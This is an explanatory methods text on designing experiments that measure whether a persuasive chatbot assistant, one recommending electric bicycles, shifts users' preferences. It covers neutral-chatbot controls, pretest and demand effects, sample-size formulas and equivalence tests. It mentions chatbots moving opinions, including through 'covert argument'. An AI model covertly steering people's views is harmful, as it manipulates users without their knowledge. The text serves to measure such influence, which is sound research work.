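Suppose researchers want to know whether a shopping assistant that recommends electric bicycles changes what commuters want. They invite people to a study of travel products and chatbots, without mentioning persuasion. In weeks 0 and 1, participants rate the same ten products from 0 to 10, including a month's bicycle hire and a month's bus pass. In week 2, the researchers randomly assign each person to talk with the assistant about their commute for ten minutes, to discuss their commute with a chatbot that asks scripted, neutral questions,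 or to have no conversation. Everyone then rates the products again, names the smallest sum of cash they would accept in place of each one, and chooses between the bicycle hire and the bus pass. One person in fifty receives what they chose. In week 4, participants rate the same products and some new ones, such as a cargo bicycle, in an apparently unrelated survey.

| Element | Rival explanation it addresses | Cost |
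|---|---|---|
| Two early ratings | Regression to the mean, and ordinary instability mistaken for influence | An extra session, more dropout, and a risk that rating changes the result |
| Random assignment | Drift, and differences between people who seek out an assistant and people who don't | Exposure is less natural |
| Neutral conversation | Ten minutes of extra thought about commuting | More participants, and the chatbot may not be neutral |
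| No conversation | Influence that both chatbots share | More participants |
| Disguised purpose | Demand effects | Participants consent without knowing the full aim |
| Cash values as a second instrument | Repeating an earlier rating, or using the scale differently | A longer questionnaire |
| Real choice | Agreement that costs nothing | Prizes, and a noisy measure |
| Delayed follow-up | Context effects that fade | Dropout, and a smaller effect to detect |

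The change from week 0 to week 1 shows how much ratings move in a week without a chatbot, which is the right baseline for the following week. Researchers interested in sceptics can also select people by their week 0 ratings and measure change from week 1. In the earlier example, people who first rated the bicycle 3 averaged 4.2 the next time. That rise would now happen before the conversation, so researchers could not attribute it to the assistant.

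A cheaper design would have everyone talk with both chatbots, in random order, and compare each person with themselves. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, show that pooling the two periods gives the correct average effect only if the average carryover from the first period is the same in both orders. Using separate groups avoids the problem of unequal carryover, which is likely here because the assistant may have a lasting influence and the neutral chatbot is supposed to have none.

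A neutral chatbot is also hard to build. GPT-4o with no assigned position still moved opinions about feminism, so the trial needs the group that has no conversation to test whether the scripted chatbot has an effect of its own.

Extra questions make the measurements more reliable as well as harder to copy from memory. If one questionnaire has reliability r, the average of k equivalent ones has reliability

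kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

In the pilot for their experiment on values, Rahman and colleagues found an average reliability of 0.76 for one short form. Combining three forms tripled the questionnaire's length, but the Spearman-Brown formula predicts a reliability of 0.90, and the observed values were 0.85 to 0.94.

### Does rating something beforehand change the result?

Rating a bicycle may make someone think harder about bicycles afterwards, or feel bound by the number she gave. The Solomon four-group design tests for this by asking only half the participants for an early rating. *Emotional Interaction between Artificial Companion Agents and the Elderly* (2016) proposed this design for testing a companion agent in an online game. The figures below are invented.

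| Early rating? | Assistant? | Average rating afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 6.7 |
| Yes | No | 6.3 |
| No | Yes | 6.6 |
| No | No | 6.1 |

The assistant's effect is 0.4 points among people who gave an early rating and 0.5 among people who did not, so the early rating reduced the effect by a fifth. The early rating also raised ratings by 0.2 points among people who never used the assistant. A study with only the groups in the top two rows would subtract out that rise but could not detect the reduced effect.

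*Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) compared designs with and without a question asked before the treatment in six studies. Asking it gave similar results with much better precision, and the paper persuaded many political scientists to do so. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) reports a larger test. Each of its 13,163 American participants took part in six short experiments, four of which, chosen at random, included a measurement before the treatment. In one experiment, for example, some people learned that foreign aid takes up about 1% of the federal budget before saying whether they supported it.

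Asking beforehand shrank the estimated effects by 20% on average (95% confidence interval 11.5% to 28.5%). The estimates shrank in 16 of the 18 combinations of experiment and sample. But asking beforehand also cut the standard error by about 41% in the experiments that compared separate groups, and by more in those that showed each person both versions of a question.

The shrinkage may come from people trying to be consistent, although many don't know whether they have been. About 30% of answers changed between the two askings. Half of the people who gave a changed answer reported that their view had stayed the same, and another 11% thought it had moved in the opposite direction. The shrinkage was concentrated among people who described their own change correctly, which would fit a wish to be consistent. But the treatment affects who describes their change correctly, so this comparison has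 the same flaw as sorting people by whether they took a chatbot's advice. Jordan and colleagues treat it as only suggestive.

Putting more questions between the two measurements did not reduce the shrinkage and, if anything, slightly increased it. However, most of these surveys took five to ten minutes, so they provide no evidence about ratings taken a week apart. A ten-minute conversation is also a much stronger treatment than a sentence about foreign aid.

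Adding the two extra groups to the commuting trial could reveal a large distortion, such as an effect that appears only in people who gave an early rating, but it would be unlikely to detect a reduction of a fifth. The difference between two effects has twice the variance of one effect, and here it is only a fifth as large, so detecting it takes 2 × 5², or 50, times as many people per group. For most trials, it makes more sense to take the early ratings without the extra groups and treat the result as probably a little too small.

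### Do participants try to help?

Researchers can measure demand effects by trying to create them. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) told a random share of participants what the researchers expected to find. Across five online surveys with more than 12,000 people, this made no detectable difference to the results. Offering a bonus for answers that fitted the hypothesis made a difference in some experiments but not on average. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results from 2,254 people, who believed the hint about the hypothesis but did not act on it.

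The wider evidence on hints about a study's hypothesis is less reassuring. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* pooled 252 results from 52 studies and found that these hints moved answers toward the hypothesis by 0.21 SD on average. The predicted range for a new study is −0.46 to +0.89 SD, so participants in some studies may well do the opposite of what they think the researchers want.

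The online results also may not apply to chatbots. The blog post *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019) raises the possibility that participants ignore hints because they are barely reading, but anyone who talks with an enthusiastic assistant for ten minutes will notice what it recommends. Mummolo and Peterson also point out that demand effects in laboratories come mainly from subtle cues in direct contact with researchers, which an automated survey lacks. A chatbot may give similar cues.

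Disguising the study's purpose can help. Rahman and colleagues told participants that the study was about giving advice and assessing AI, and revealed their interest in values only at the end, when participants could withdraw their data. Frantzi and colleagues asked about social media and climate change alongside the question on feminism. Asking participants afterwards whether they guessed the purpose is a weaker safeguard, because *The good-subject effect* (2008) found signs that such questions miss much of what participants know.

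Because the researchers in the commuting trial can't hide the assistant's enthusiasm, they should also estimate how much a demand effect could bias the result. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) pushed participants' beliefs about the researchers' aims in both directions and used the resulting answers as bounds. Across 11 standard tasks, the bounds averaged 0.13 SD. In the commuting trial, the researchers could ask a random part of each group, as a favour, to rate the bicycle higher or lower than they normally would. Suppose the assistant's apparent effect is 0.40 SD, the request for lower ratings takes 0.08 SD off the assistant group's average, and the request for higher ratings adds 0.07 SD to the control group's. The effect would still be 0.25 SD in the worst case.

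*The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference* (Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of worst case on four well-known findings from behavioural economics. Even opposite requests to the two groups did not eliminate or reverse any effect that had a clear direction. In the larger online samples, though, they could produce a statistically significant effect where there should have been none. The concern is therefore with very small effects. A demand effect of 0.13 SD would account for about a third of the 0.36 SD that one open political conversation produced, but it is nearly four times the 0.034 SD from eight weeks of covert argument. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026), a review, concludes that good design is normally enough and that bounds work well where doubts remain.

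### How many people the trial needs

The sample size depends on how small an effect the researchers want to detect and how well early ratings predict later ones. For two groups of equal size,

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 − r²) / d²,

where d is the effect in SDs and r is the correlation between the early and later ratings. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a true effect, known as power, at 80%. Without an early rating, r is zero. The formula assumes that researchers use the early rating to predict the later one, which is at least as precise as subtracting it.

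| True effect | No early rating | r = 0.8 | r = 0.94 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 SD | 120 | 45 | 15 |
| 0.10 SD | 1,600 | 570 | 180 |
| 0.034 SD | 13,600 | 4,900 | 1,600 |

Halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed, so studies of tiny effects must be very large. A reliable early rating greatly reduces that number, but the right-hand column is too optimistic for most trials. Its correlation of 0.94 comes from the experiment on feminism, in which only minutes separated the two ratings. For ratings a week or more apart, a correlation of 0.8 would be good.

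The second early rating offsets part of its added expense by reducing the sample the study needs. If any two ratings correlate at 0.8, the average of two early ratings correlates with the later one at 0.84, and the required sample size falls from 4,900 to about 3,900.

If early ratings shrink the effect by a fifth, as in the political experiments, the required sample grows by a factor of 1/0.8², or about 1.6. It rises from 4,900 to 7,600, still far below the 13,600 needed without them. At r = 0.6, the gain in precision only offsets the smaller effect, so early ratings no longer reduce the required sample. With a noisier measure, a trial would detect more without an early rating, if the 20% figure applies to that measure.

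If 40% of the assistant's effect remains at the week-4 follow-up, detecting it with the same power takes more than six times as many people (1/0.4² = 6.25) as detecting the full effect, and some participants will have dropped out by then. Researchers who care about lasting change should therefore calculate the sample size from the effect they expect at the follow-up.

### What counts as a change in one person

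A clinician or a court may want to know whether a particular person changed. The reliable change index divides that person's change by the SD of change, SD × √(2(1 − r)), where r is the measure's reliability. A value beyond ±1.96 passes the clinicians' threshold described earlier. In the experiment on value questionnaires, the score for personal focus had an SD of 0.837 and one form had a reliability of about 0.76. The SD of change is then 0.58, so a person has to move by about 1.1 points before measurement error becomes an unlikely explanation. The chatbots' average effect was only about 0.4 points.

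The threshold of 1.1 is approximate because 0.76 is the average reliability across four groups of values, not the reliability of the combined score. A reliability of 0.66 would raise the threshold to 1.35, and 0.84 would lower it to 0.93. People in the pilot also filled in all the forms in one sitting, so the threshold leaves out drift and would be too low for a trial that lasted weeks.

If a chatbot raised everyone's score by exactly 0.4 points, about 10% of people would cross the upper threshold, compared with 2.5% without a chatbot. That excess would be good evidence that the chatbot influenced the group, but about 90% of the people it influenced would show no reliable change. Researchers would have to average about eight measurements before the conversation and eight after it to lower the threshold to 0.4 points. This works only if the measurement errors are independent and the person's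 values don't drift in the meantime.

### Showing that an effect is negligible

A result that isn't statistically significant may mean that the assistant has no effect or that the trial was too small to detect one. Researchers can help readers judge by reporting the smallest effect the trial was likely to detect, as Rahman and colleagues do beside each null result. For instance, the effects of their three chatbots differed by at most 0.145 points, but the experiment had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was 0.372 points or more.

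An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim of no effect. Before collecting data, researchers choose a margin, Δ, below which an effect would be too small to matter. They then test whether the effect is significantly below +Δ and significantly above −Δ. Passing both tests at the 5% level is the same as having a 90% confidence interval that lies entirely between −Δ and +Δ.

The values experiment shows how hard it is to establish that an effect has disappeared. One task after the conversations, the largest remaining difference from the control group was 0.083 points, with a standard error of roughly 0.13 and a 90% interval from about −0.13 to +0.30. To conclude that the effect had disappeared, one would have to treat a difference of 0.3 points as negligible, even though the smallest original effect was only slightly larger than that.

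If the assistant truly has no effect, the number of people needed for an 80% chance of passing is

people per group = 2 × (1.645 + 1.28)² × (1 − r²) / Δ².

With r = 0.8 and a margin of 0.1 SD, the study needs about 620 participants per group. A margin of 0.034 SD would require about 5,300. Choosing the margin is a judgment about consequences, so the margin should be tighter for an assistant with millions of users than for one used in a single shop.

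### Opposite changes that cancel

An equivalence test on averages would miss an assistant that moved half of the commuters up a point and the other half down. But such opposite effects also make the changes more spread out. If individual effects are unrelated to ordinary fluctuations,

variance of change with the assistant = variance of change without it + variance of the individual effects.

In the earlier example, with a rating SD of 1.5 and r = 0.6, ordinary changes have a variance of 1.8. The opposite effects add 1 to this variance, which raises the SD of change by 25%, from 1.34 to 1.67. With 500 people in each group, that increase would be more than five standard errors.

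Jordan and colleagues used this comparison in an experiment on importing prescription drugs from Canada. They told some participants that Democrats tend to favour the policy and Republicans tend to oppose it, which should push the views of the two parties' supporters apart. On a scale from 0 to 1, the information raised the standard deviation of change by 0.058 among strong partisans and by 0.031 among people who only leaned toward a party.

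Small opposite effects are very hard to find this way. If the assistant moved half the commuters up by 0.3 points and half down by 0.3, the SD of change would rise by only 2.5%. Detecting that would take about 13,000 people per group, while detecting a 0.3-point rise in everybody would take about 250. A wider spread can also mean that the conversation made answers more erratic, for example by making people forget their earlier answers, so the neutral conversation is the better comparison here.

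Predicting who will move in which direction is more efficient. The researchers could ask in advance whether people enjoy cycling, then estimate the assistant's effect separately for those who do and those who don't. But the question may bring cycling to mind. *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (2023) proves that, without further assumptions, asking first reveals nothing about how the effect would differ between such groups if nobody had asked. It is more plausible to assume that the question makes little difference if it is asked in an earlier survey, and experiments that did this found similar effects. The best place for the question is the week 0 questionnaire, two weeks before the conversation.
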